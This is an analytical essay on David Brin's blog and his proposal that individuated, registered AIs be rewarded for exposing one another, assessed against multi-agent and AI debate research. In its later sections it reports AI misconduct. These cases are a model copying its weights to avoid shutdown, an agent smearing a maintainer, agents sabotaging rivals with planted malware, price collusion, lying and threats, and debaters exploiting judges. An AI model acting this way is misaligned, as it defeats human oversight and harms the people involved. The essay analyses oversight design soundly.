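# Contrary Brin: David Brin's blog on transparency, the singularity and AI accountability

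## The blog and the argument of The Transparent Society

*Contrary Brin* is the blog of David Brin, an American physicist and science fiction writer. Brin earned a doctorate in physics at the University of California, San Diego, with research on comets, and became known for the Uplift novels, in which older species engineer younger ones into intelligence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Brin, David* ranks only Greg Bear above him in importance among the hard science fiction writers who appeared in the 1980s. His best-known non-fiction book, *The Transparent Society* (1998), contains the argument he has since applied to artificial intelligence, mostly on the blog.

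### The blog

According to the notes on Brin's page for *AIlien Minds*, a 2026 book about AI, the blog began in 2004. By the following autumn it had regulars. In *Looking Toward Tomorrow*, Brin (2005) listed recommended books and blogs, and in the comments he told newcomers what the old-timers already knew.

Brin's posts rarely keep to one subject. In one post from November 2007, Brin (2007) went from Wikileaks to birth order, then to a book on repelling alien invaders, the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions and a satirical CV of George W. Bush. The previous post sorted Bush's supporters into "ostriches", whom a patient friend might still persuade, and "rabid lemmings", who were beyond persuasion. In it, Brin calls himself an ornery contrarian who can criticize in all directions, though most of his criticism is of the right.

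The AI posts are structured the same way. Brin (2024), in *Contemplating life*, promotes a conference talk, critiques an interview with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommends some essays on consciousness, and then postpones the discussion of robot lovers he promised at the start. Brin (2025), in *Science as the ultimate accountability process*, closes with political notes under a warning that "rant mode" is on. Readers have to pick the argument out from links, mentions of Brin's novels and attacks on the Republican Party. Whole passages also recur from one post to the next with little change.

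Readers contribute to the blog, which suits Brin's main claim that people find their mistakes when somebody else points them out. The 2005 book list drew 32 comments, in which people added their own blogs and one reader discussed the mirror of Brin's website he ran for Asia and Australia. Another reader called "decent conservative" an oxymoron. Brin replied that such talk only helps the other side's worst people, and later asked everyone what a new GI Bill might look like. In a comment thread, Brin (2012) invited readers to devise bets that would embarrass a right-wing uncle and promised to post the ten best. In May 2023 he listed three forms that people expect AI to take, hinted at a fourth, and left commenters to work it out.

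### The argument for looking back

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the opening chapter of the 1998 book, Brin describes two near-future cities. Both have cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one city, only the police get the pictures. In the other, any citizen can call up any street camera and also look in on police headquarters, so an officer who arrests a shoplifter knows that strangers are checking how she does it. Homes stay off limits. Brin calls the second arrangement reciprocal transparency, meaning that the people under observation can also watch the watchers, including the state and the rich.

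Brin's argument starts from a forecast that surveillance will spread whether or not people want it. He pointed to about 300,000 cameras in Britain and to the disguised cameras that parents were buying to check on babysitters. The price of these disguised cameras had fallen from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. The spread of phone cameras has since confirmed that forecast.

Brin then argues that hiding will fail. Encryption protects an e-mail as it crosses the network, but not from a wasp-sized camera on the ceiling that films the keyboard. In March 2024 he made the same point about DNA, after people had begun to worry that generative AI would be able to interpret their genetic data. He answered that everyone sheds DNA in flakes of skin wherever they go, so nobody can keep it secret, and that exposing whoever would misuse it is better protection.

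The usual alternative is a law that forbids the powerful to look. Brin thinks such a law is unenforceable because the rich, the police and a technically skilled elite will get the devices anyway, openly or in secret. He repeats the novelist Robert Heinlein's prediction that privacy laws will merely "make the bugs smaller". Citizens of the first city may even believe an official announcement that the cameras are gone. Since Brin expects the powerful to see regardless, he wants ordinary people to have the means to see too. Brin (2006) accordingly suggested giving video cameras to freedom activists in developing countries.

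The step about laws is the weakest, because a rule can be useful even if some people evade it. A ban on secret filming can keep the film out of court, increase the penalties for those caught and deter a firm with a reputation to lose. Brin's DNA example also seems to need laws of this kind. Exposing an insurer that misuses genetic data hurts the insurer only if a court, a regulator or its customers then act. But the book is more moderate than the parable. Brin says the two cities may be a gross oversimplification, denies that candor is always better than secrecy, and thinks people may be able to keep both their liberty and some privacy.

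Brin goes further and argues that openness protects privacy. Diners in a crowded restaurant seldom stare at one another, in part because the other diners would catch them. If there were paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole and watch without that risk. This argument is persuasive for people who share a room and care what the others think of them, but it applies poorly to a company's database, where nobody can see the person looking. In the March 2024 post, Brin also conceded that neighbors watching one another can go badly, as when a social credit system lets a conformist majority bully dissidents and eccentrics.

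### Criticism and the competitive arenas

Brin values visibility because it enables what he calls reciprocal accountability, in which rivals of similar power watch one another and speak up about errors and abuses. He contrasts this with preaching and commandments, which he says top elites issued for six thousand years while becoming the leading liars themselves.

Brin argues that everybody is deluded about something, but people seldom have identical delusions, so one person can often spot a mistake that another cannot. But nobody enjoys correction, and rulers have usually had the means to silence their critics, which has led to disastrous decisions. He sums this up in the maxim "Criticism Is the Only Known Antidote to Error", or CITOKATE. "Only" is too strong, since experiments and accidents also reveal mistakes when no critic is present. In *Akademos*, a parable about openness, Brin makes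 the weaker claim that criticism is "the best antidote", which is enough for his argument. He also grants that the critic is sometimes wrong.

Free speech alone can produce much noise and little correction. Brin thinks criticism improves things only when it is part of a contest whose rules make cheating hard and let the better theory or product win much of the time. *Disputation Arenas*, an article from 2000, names four such arenas: science, democracy, the courts and markets. Elsewhere he adds a fifth, sport, which shows most clearly that competition depends on rules and referees. In the article's four arenas, rivals first withdraw to prepare in safety and then come together to compete.

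| Arena | Where rivals prepare | Where they meet | What improves over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Laboratories | Conferences | Models of the world |
| Democracy | Parties | Elections | Policies |
| Courts | Confidential talks between lawyer and client | The courtroom | The law itself |
| Markets | Companies | Shops | Goods and services |

Brin compares the two phases to evolution, in which separated populations diverge and then compete when they meet again. He regards these contests as positive-sum because their rules leave the participants as a whole better off, even though particular theories, candidates and firms lose. He does not call them efficient, since a good idea may fail several times before it prevails.

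In 2000 Brin hoped that the internet would become another arena of the same rank. He judged that it had the first phase but lacked the second. Like-minded people easily gathered behind passwords, where they got used to caricaturing their opponents, but nothing drew them out to face those opponents under fair rules. Claims came back even after someone had decisively refuted them.

The first phase depends on a degree of secrecy, so even Brin's model institutions are not fully transparent. He also thinks that good rules are not enough. Brin notes that nearly every new Latin American state copied the constitutional checks and balances of the United States early in the nineteenth century, and that none stayed consistently free. He thinks the American version lasted because stories, songs and later films had also taught the public to suspect authority. This is a large historical claim based on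 a quick comparison, but it means that his theory requires a population of willing critics as well as rules.

### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, thinks Brin's scheme overlooks differences in power. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), he gives the example of a police officer who stops someone and demands identification. The officer can use it to search databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the person no comparable power.

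Schneier proposes treating existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to its recipient. To use invented numbers, suppose a citizen and an agency each disclose ten units of information to the other. If the citizen's exponent is 1 and the agency's is 2, the citizen gains 10 and the agency gains 100, so the gap between them grows even though the exchange was equal. Schneier concludes that forced openness is generally good when it applies to government and bad when it applies to ordinary people. Boing Boing (2008), a group blog, endorsed the column and added that nobody can be sure the powerful have disclosed everything. Its example was a special high-security tax-filing system for the very rich in Britain, which had only recently come to light.

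Brin replied the same year with *In Defense of a Transparent Society*. He does not really dispute the exponent, but says that modern institutions exist to deal with it. One method is to set elites against each other: unions against management, regulators against moguls, trial lawyers against corporations. Another is for citizens to pool their influence in campaigning organizations to raise their common exponent. He adds that secrecy would make the disparity worse, because the strong also gain more from secrets than the weak do.

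He then argues against exposing only the powerful. Somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and Brin expects the powerful to make that decision and exploit every exception. He asks for a single case in history of an elite that let itself be blinded. This is his best point, but it also works against him, because an elite that refuses to be blinded may also refuse to let the public look in. He can at least answer that objection with precedents, since legislatures have passed freedom-of-information acts, open-meeting rules and truth-in-lending laws. Schneier also supports open-government laws.

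A case in Schneier's article helps show both the strength and the limits of the reply. In 2005 New York police arrested Erik Crespo, aged seventeen, over a shooting in an elevator. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath ever questioning him. After the defense introduced the recording as evidence, the prosecution offered seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was indicted for perjury. Brin can fairly claim this as a success for citizens watching the authorities in return. But the recording helped Crespo only because he also had a lawyer to use it and a court that would hear it.

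Brin is less convincing when he says that judges throw out the arrests of people who film the police "every time". He cites no cases, and someone whose charge is dismissed may still have spent a night in a cell. His answer to Boing Boing's doubt about hidden secrets is to pay informers. In 2007 he proposed a "Henchman's Prize", a yearly award of a million dollars, with a new identity if needed, for whoever blew the whistle on the worst wrongdoing anywhere. The prize might bring out some secrets, but nobody could know what share of the total they made up.

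So Schneier's objection limits Brin's argument. Mutual visibility protects weak people only where they have allies or institutions about as strong as those they are watching.

### The writing on AI, by date

AI was on the blog early. The 2005 reading list included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes ours and change becomes too fast to foresee. Brin enjoyed the book and said he did not entirely agree with it. His own main pieces on AI came later:

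- Probably between 2007 and 2009, a blog post compared making AIs with raising children who outgrow their parents. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that follows nanotechnology and other new technologies, quoted it on an undated page that describes a book of 1988 as nearly twenty years old.
- In about 2016, Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, sorted AI research into six routes and singled out secret projects, such as Wall Street's trading programs, as the most worrying.
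- In 2022, in the journal *Neohelicon*, he argued that flat systems do better than top-down ones in nature and among nations, and that AIs might find this record more compelling than anything humans tell them.
- In May 2023, on the blog, he set out the three formats that he says most people assume AI will take: a servant of a company or state, a copy that spreads everywhere, or a single dominant system.
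- In May 2024 he gave a keynote at the RSA Conference, a large computer-security meeting in San Francisco, which examined those formats in detail and recommended competition among AIs under rules.
- In March 2026 he published *AIlien Minds*, which Brin presents as drawing lessons for AI from earlier leaps in what people could know, from writing to the internet. He has been updating it on the blog.

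## Brin's proposal: separate, identifiable AIs that report on one another

Brin's proposal applies to machines what *The Transparent Society* recommended for people and governments. He wants the most powerful AIs to be separate individuals with lasting identities, each able to gain by exposing the others' misdeeds. He thinks almost everyone in the field assumes that AI will take one of three forms, all of which he believes end badly, so he usually begins by attacking those alternatives.

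### The three formats

In the first format, an AI serves the company or government that made it, which Brin calls a castle. In the second, an AI copies itself into every computer it can reach, like the creature in the film *The Blob*. In the third, AI merges into a single dominant system, which Brin calls Skynet after the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Brin (2026), in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, objects to the castles as a repeat of feudalism and counts about three dozen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. He also doubts that the lords would stay in charge. In August 2024 he predicted that central control of AI in China, even if it succeeded at first, would only speed the change from the Politburo controlling Skynet to Skynet controlling the Politburo.

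Blobs escape control by mutating as they spread, and they may clog the internet until it is useless. They also make it hard to tell who is responsible for anything. In May 2023 Brin wrote that Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, had asked how anyone could give an AI in any of the three formats citizenship or the vote. The problem is most obvious with a blob, which could copy itself a million times before an election.

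A single ruling AI, like Skynet, would have no rivals left to notice its mistakes. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) grants that such rule might be stable, but he also expects it to be sterile and brittle.

Brin found all three formats in Eric Schmidt's interview with the magazine *Noema*. Schmidt predicted millions of AI agents, language models that can learn something new and act on it, and said that agents belonging to different people would eventually combine to solve problems. He thought all would be fine as long as the companies were well run, Western and exposed to lawsuits, and he praised governments for setting up institutes to monitor the strongest models. But he also wanted to limit the proliferation of the most powerful systems. Brin took this as trust in companies as castle lords, trust in government as the king who regulates them, and a vision of agents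 combining into a blob that either ruins the Web or turns into Skynet. He asked how proliferation could be limited if there were going to be millions of agents.

The criticism is only partly fair. Schmidt does not explain what would check the agents once they start working together. But a few companies could run millions of agents on a few closely held models, so his two statements are compatible. Brin also divides the formats differently here than elsewhere, separating companies from governments and combining the blob with Skynet. The three formats are a loose list of habits of thought, and an actual AI could fit more than one.

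### The argument in seven steps

On May 17, 2025, Brin set out the case for a fourth option in seven steps, each of which he considers hard to deny:

1. Everybody is deluded to some degree. Present AIs are too, and future ones will probably express their delusions more convincingly.
2. Delusions differ, so people can often see each other's.
3. Most rulers silenced their critics and governed terribly as a result.
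4. The Enlightenment combined flatter societies with free speech. Kings and owners lost the power to escape criticism, and people discovered errors and opportunities faster.
5. AIs already try to evade correction, and more capable ones will probably do the same.
6. Human beings and their institutions will not follow AI reasoning quickly or clearly enough to judge it, but other AIs will.
7. Nearly all the methods that made modern societies work set rivals to check one another, so people should reward AIs for catching each other's mistakes and misdeeds.

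Brin had been making the historical half of this argument about people since the 1990s, but the claims about AI are newer and need their own evidence. As an example of evasion, he cited a safety evaluation in which OpenAI's model o1 tried to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when it appeared that it might be shut down and replaced. A case Brin reported in May 2026 fits better, because trying to survive is not quite the same as dodging criticism. After Scott Shambaugh rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to a widely used software library, the agent wrote and published an attack on his reputation. Brin allows that a faulty prompt may have caused the attack.

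Brin compares people overseeing AI to grandfathers who still control the family's money but have to take a teenager's word about new technology. His remedy is to find other teenagers who understand the technology and have a reason to speak up. The AIs would also compete to get better at explaining the moral choices left to people. People would still have to judge between explanations they could not fully check, but that is easier than following the reasoning unaided, much as a juror can choose between two expert witnesses without being able to do either expert's job.

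### Individuation, rewards and reproduction

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin names three conditions for reciprocal accountability among AIs. The post accompanied a *Wired* essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*.

The first condition is individuation, which means making each powerful AI a distinct entity with a lasting identity that others can credit, blame and reward. Brin wants incentives for the top AIs to become individuals, because rivalry is impossible among servants of one company, parts of a blob or organs of a Skynet. Suppose two copies of a program share one store of computing time. If one reports the other's misconduct, it wins a thousand hours and the other loses a thousand. The shared store is unchanged, so neither copy has a reason to report. If they were individuals with separate stores, the one that reported would be a thousand hours better off.

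Brin therefore thinks that having one chat program look for faults in another is not enough. In an April 2023 podcast for the engineering company Jacobs, he said that programs without a sense of individuality have no motive to become humanity's protectors. He called for research into "cell walls" around AIs, so that each would regard itself as an individual with its own interests. He models this on scientists who are egotistical enough to enjoy smashing a rival's false theory.

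Brin gave a similar answer in March 2026 to a reader who had recommended a framework in which AI agents bid for tasks, earn reputations and leave every step open to audit. He replied in the comments on *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (Brin, 2026), a post about his book, that such a structure still needs incentives for accountability, and that incentives work only on entities with individuality. The post reprints a summary by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that Brin praised as accurate. According to the summary, AIs cannot build reputations without distinct identities, and nobody can hold them accountable as a market would without reputations.

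The second condition is a reward for exposing rivals. Brin suggests memory, processor space or access to resources in the physical world. In the Jacobs interview he imagined an AI that uncovers a plot by a Skynet-like program and receives a quadrillion computing cycles on a supercomputer, which it uses to hunt for more plots. The number is only illustrative, because one processor core running at three billion cycles a second would use up a quadrillion in about four days. But the example shows an advantage of rewarding AIs with computing power, since the best detectives would gain the most capacity for detection.

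A detective that kept winning might grow into a Skynet itself. The third condition, which Brin admits could be tricky, is meant to prevent that by having successful AIs produce descendants instead of growing without limit. AIs that become bigger and smarter and also act benevolently would win the right to reproduce, provided their offspring are small enough to keep the competition fair. Borrowing from biology, Brin suggests they might reproduce by mitosis, in which a cell divides into two copies, or by meiosis, which produces eggs and sperm and so allows two parents to mix their traits.

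Brin also wants reproduction controlled because he believes that AIs are already evolving, since programs that persist and copy themselves become common whatever their designers intended. This is also why he rejects isolation as a safeguard. In May 2026 he discussed a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a single server with no network connection and vanishes when someone unplugs it. He argued that chaining or isolating AIs gives them an incentive to escape, that some eventually will, and that all later AIs will descend from those. The argument works only if escaped AIs can find computers to run on and make copies there, and good security could make both difficult.

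By August 2026 Brin was comparing AIs that would report on other AIs to dogs that hold off wolves. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, Brin (2026) complains that nobody is breeding such dogs, and calls competition under well-defined incentives the only conceivable route to a "soft landing", his phrase for the arrival of powerful AI without disaster.

### Registered identity

Rewards and penalties achieve little if an AI can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. Brin therefore proposes registered identity, a checkable ID tied to a particular piece of hardware. Anyone can copy software perfectly, but if only one physical device can prove that an AI is the one on the register, the copies cannot all claim its reputation. A reader of Brin's May 2026 post wrote that each human runs on individual hardware, and that if an AI does not, it is hard to see how the book's solutions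 apply to it.

One variant would put the register on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, so that no single agency could secretly alter the entries. A blockchain can show which digital key signed a statement but not how many copies of an AI hold that key, so it protects better against a corrupt registrar than against duplicates.

An AI that lost its registration would be as clever as before, but it would lose the reputation attached to its old identity and the business of anyone who insists on seeing an ID. It would also lose its claim to rewards and offspring, since nobody could tell which AI to credit. How severe this punishment is depends on how many people and AIs check for registration. It would be mild if an unregistered AI could easily find customers and computers.

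Even registered AIs might only pretend to compete. Brin expects AIs to understand separation easily, since they can divide into units whenever they like. He thinks the problem will be keeping the units separate, so that they "truly and sincerely compete".

### Laws, lawyers and referees

Many people would prefer to build good behavior into AIs from the start, but Brin concluded that the best-known scheme for doing so, Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, would fail. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. Brin had studied the laws closely to write *Foundation's Triumph*, a novel that ties up the loose ends of Asimov's universe.

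Brin's objection is partly economic. In May 2023 he argued that companies have no incentive to pay for embedding such laws deeply and checking that every system follows them. He made an exception for Wall Street, which he says embeds the wrong laws. In the Jacobs interview he listed five laws that he believes require high-frequency trading programs to be predatory, insatiable, amoral, relentless and secretive. He offered no evidence that firms write such rules into their software, and a program that simply pursues profit and hides its strategy from competitors might look the same from outside.

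Brin has no more faith in moral instruction for AIs than in preaching to people, which he says mainly influences those already inclined to behave well. In *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re*, Brin (2026) points out that for any ethical lesson, AIs find innumerable counterexamples in their training data.

His main objection is that very intelligent beings bound by laws become lawyers. They obey the wording but interpret it to suit themselves, as Asimov's robots eventually did. Human societies already contain such beings, and Brin told the Jacobs interviewer that someone attacked by a clever, predatory lawyer hires another one. In March 2024 Brin found the same idea in the television series *Person of Interest*, in which two competing AIs tend to cancel out each other's worst traits.

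The analogy with opposing lawyers is a good one, but the legal system involves more than rivalry. Lawyers argue before a judge, under laws that neither side wrote, and can lose their licenses for serious cheating. Withdrawing an AI's registered identity would be the equivalent of disbarment. The analogy therefore supports using rivalry alongside rules rather than in place of them.

In 2023, a reader warned that competition could become an arms race among AIs and wrote that competitive games need "rules and referees". Brin replied that he agreed at all levels and that this was his point. He sees politics as a process in which people compete over policies, then cooperate to establish them. Humans would thus set up the contest and decide what it rewards, as they did for markets, courts and the other arenas he admires. They would also remain answerable for some results. Brin confirms that his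 book explores a future in which a named person must take responsibility for decisions that AI helped to make, as a doctor does by signing a diagnosis.

He does not expect human control to last, however. In the same post he criticizes ChatGPT's summary of his book for missing how AIs could hold one another accountable "even after the corporations and governments lose control". After that, the AIs themselves would have to want the system. In January 2026 Brin gave two reasons why they might. One is his 2022 argument that the record of flat systems may persuade them. The other comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. He supposes that AIs may blame the silence on societies that settled into top-down rule and stagnated, and may decide to try something else. This reason is very speculative, as the silence has many other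 possible explanations.

Brin says that every competitive system quickly dissolves without regulation, so some authority would still have to write the rules. He imagines that AIs might create "just barely enough overmind" to do this. His model is the planetary consciousness in his novel *Earth*, which repairs the worst damage and otherwise interferes very little. He compares this with the Chinese Communist Party, a narrow group that supervises more competitive systems below it. He thinks the party interferes too much, though he admits that the outcome is still open. He does not say how to prevent an overmind from interfering too much as well.

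### AIs as children

Brin also hopes that people will raise AIs as their children, an approach he described in May 2025 as format "#4b" or perhaps a fifth format. He expects that such AIs could be dangerous as teenagers but would generally return love with love, and he cites the 2013 film *Her* as an illustration. He considers this approach fully compatible with competition among AIs. In a short statement of January 2026, Brin (2026) named child-raising, along with rivalry between lawyers, businesses and scientists, as a source of tools that society already has for dealing with AI.

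Brin also uses the comparison to address cheating. He assumes that some AI will try to become a Skynet or flood the world with its offspring, and that others will fail in ways he cannot imagine. Rules may limit this, but he thinks there comes a point "when you must trust your children", who may find better ways to get the benefits of fair competition than their parents could.

In the same 2023 post, Brin wrote that the most powerful AIs must be able to say "I am me", since an entity with no sense of self cannot be anyone's rival. Chatbots were already saying "I" to everyone by then. In March 2026 he objected to this, linking it to documented cases of harm, and proposed that AIs should have to earn the right to say "I". Only the very top AIs would qualify, and only after criticizing one another's worthiness.

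## Would AIs hold one another to account? Objections and evidence

### Copies and individuals

Brin designed his rewards and penalties for individuals, and it is unclear whether an AI can be one. When a blog reader objected in May 2026 that an AI may have no hardware of its own, another replied that people don't run entirely on their own hardware either, because someone who loves you carries a partial copy of you. Unlike that partial copy, though, a copy of an AI can sign contracts or break into a computer.

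Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that even one conversation with a language model can jump between chips in different parts of the world. They imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies work with agents built on other companies' models, and at some point the group uses a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI calls, some of the agents no longer exist. The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. Brin needs a way to decide between these counts, because a penalty on the wrong AI will not deter the culprit.

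Arbel and his co-authors distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification ties each act of an AI to a responsible human. Thick identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, which is close to what Brin calls individuation.

Most technical proposals rely on IDs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behavior, a cryptographic key and a link to an accountable human. The fingerprint can help reveal that someone has swapped one model for another, but thousands of agents running the same release share a fingerprint, so the keys have to distinguish them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that IDs can be stolen. Brin's idea of tying the ID to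 a physical device would make theft harder, but Ramil and colleagues leave out secure hardware so that their scheme will work on as many machines as possible. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described all such schemes as too new to judge.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the question of what an AI really is by treating personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can separate and assign as needed. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, even though the ship isn't conscious. This law developed because shipowners were often far away and hard to sue. A court could similarly seize an AI's funds or its license to operate. The AI would need only a stable "address" where others can find it and make it bear the consequences.

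Leibo and colleagues also explain why this is harder with software. People can hardly change their bodies and social ties to escape punishment, but an AI might clone itself and obtain new credentials, like a company that closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an easier method, in which a developer alters 1% of a punished model and releases it as a new one. Leibo and colleagues suggest putting new agents from a punished operator on probation. They also propose reviving the medieval practice of outlawry. Others would refuse to deal with an agent that had lost its registration, because anyone who did would risk a penalty too. This would strengthen Brin's proposal for registered identity by giving others a reason to check the register.

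Arbel and colleagues propose that property could make AIs behave as individuals. Their "A-corp" is a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, which an AI could spend only with the company's digital certificate. A manager that shared the certificate with an AI pursuing other goals could lose everything, so managers would be careful about whom they let in, and badly run A-corps would go broke. The survivors would behave like individuals however many copies worked inside them. This is the best answer to the blog reader, since a bank account could then serve some of the purposes that a body serves for a human. It is still only a theory, though, and separate ownership would not ensure different ways of thinking, since two A-corps could run the same model and make the same mistakes.

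### Rivals that fight and rivals that collude

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes what happened when Claude agents got in one another's way. In each run, researchers had three copies of one model translate the same Python program, each into a different language. The copies started with no information about one another. The researchers carried out 120 four-hour runs for each model.

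All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although the Mythos models often locked the others out first. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the programming languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the losers accepted the result and gave up their instructions.

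Brin thought the study confirmed his view. Anthropic had written that agents lack the norms, reputations and means of recourse that restrain people, and Brin wanted to add "incentives" and "accountability" to the list. He is right that the setup offered no reward for exposing sabotage and no referee to decide which language should win. But the agents did have incentives, since each could complete its task only if the others failed, and this rivalry led to the malware. Later models made peace far more often under the same rules, so changing the models achieved what Brin expects from changing the incentives. This gives some support to people who want to build good behavior into AIs from the start.

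A pricing experiment in the same report is stronger evidence against Brin's argument. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, gave them identical wholesale prices and had each maximize its own profit. They were close to the separate, self-interested competitors Brin wants. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

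Agents built on the same model also tend to think alike. When 30 of them began building a game together, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Brin counts on rivals having different delusions, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. His contest would probably need models from different developers.

Real incidents have not yet produced informers either. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses cases from the past year in which AI agents coordinated without permission. In the most serious one, no evidence has emerged that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Anderson concedes that the agents that found one another may already have been cheating, which would make them unlikely informers. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that agents may also protect their peers without being told to.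 However, a replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference when the colleague at risk was human.

Training AIs to compete can itself do harm. Anderson recounts that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. This behavior disappeared when Anthropic removed that training and some related business training.

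The best evidence for Brin's view comes from human cartels. Idowu and colleagues recount how the truck maker MAN revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission and so escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, while other members were fined heavily. They propose a similar scheme for AIs, in which the first colluding agent to hand over its logs would go unpunished and later ones would get less leniency. Platforms could also add whistleblower agents. They also cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs reliably learned to collude. A large enough penalty for charging more than the market average brought the collusion close to zero.

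So incentives can break up a cartel, at least among simple programs. But that penalty was automatic, because prices are easy to check. Brin's AIs would accuse one another of plots and deceptions, and somebody would have to decide which accusations were true.

### Judging the accusations

Whether an AI does better to report or to collude can depend on how often the judges accept true reports. Brin gives no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose an AI gains 50 units of computing time when the judges accept its report, loses 20 when they reject it, and gets 30 from a collusive deal if it keeps quiet. If the judges accept 90% of true reports, an honest report is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 = 43 on average, so the AI does better to report. If they accept only 60%, it is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 20 = 22, so the AI does better to collude. The two choices are equal when the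 judges accept about 71% of true reports.

Lying follows the same arithmetic. For an AI that has no deal to give up, inventing accusations pays once the judges accept more than about 29% of false reports. Changing the reward or the penalty helps with one problem and worsens the other:

| Reward | Penalty | Honest report, 90% accepted | Honest report, 60% accepted | False reports pay above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
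| 50 | 20 | 43 | 22 | 29% accepted |
| 100 | 20 | 88 | 52 | 17% accepted |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% accepted |

Doubling the reward makes honest reporting better than collusion even with poor judges, but it also makes lying attractive sooner. More accurate judges make both collusion and lying less attractive. Distrust among the colluders would also discourage collusion. If there were an even chance that a partner would report first and the AI would lose its share, collusion would be worth only 15, and honest reporting would be the better choice even at 60%.

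Experiments on AI debate come closest to measuring how good the judges might be. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Most early successes came from tests in which only the debaters could read the source text, so the quotations they supplied may explain part of the benefit.

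*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three short turns each. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read the debate and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

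Among people who judged alone, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Hearing an opponent helped, as Brin would expect. But guessing would be right half the time. If Brin's judges accepted true reports at a rate of 57.6%, collusion would still be worthwhile in the first row of the table.

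Groups were more accurate than individuals, reaching 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence. They also found that the most confident 28% of individual judgments were right 75% of the time. A court that ruled only when it was confident would therefore make fewer mistakes but leave most accusations undecided.

Using weaker AIs as judges did not reliably help. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The results from panels of AI judges are more encouraging for Brin, because they support his belief that criticism works when the critics have different delusions. When seven copies of one model discussed a case, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were correct than when they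 were mistaken. In panels of different models, they gave in more often when they were mistaken.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested something closer to Brin's informers. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second could endorse or attack the solution, and a weaker AI gave the verdict. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of simply accepting them. Adding rebuttals had no measurable effect.

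Five pairings are too few to establish this rule, but it is plausible, and it is a problem for Brin. If people cannot follow AI reasoning, as he assumes, they may also be unable to check an accusation and have to rely on the informer's word. One remedy would be to reward only accusations that come with evidence people can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. That would work for faulty code, but less well for a claim that another AI is secretly disloyal.

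The AIs in both experiments had also not been trained to win such disputes, whereas Brin's informers would depend on their winnings. Carro and colleagues report mixed results from work that does train debaters. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models trained through debate were less likely to game their rewards than models trained with a standard method that relies on AI feedback.

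### Brin's claim to originality

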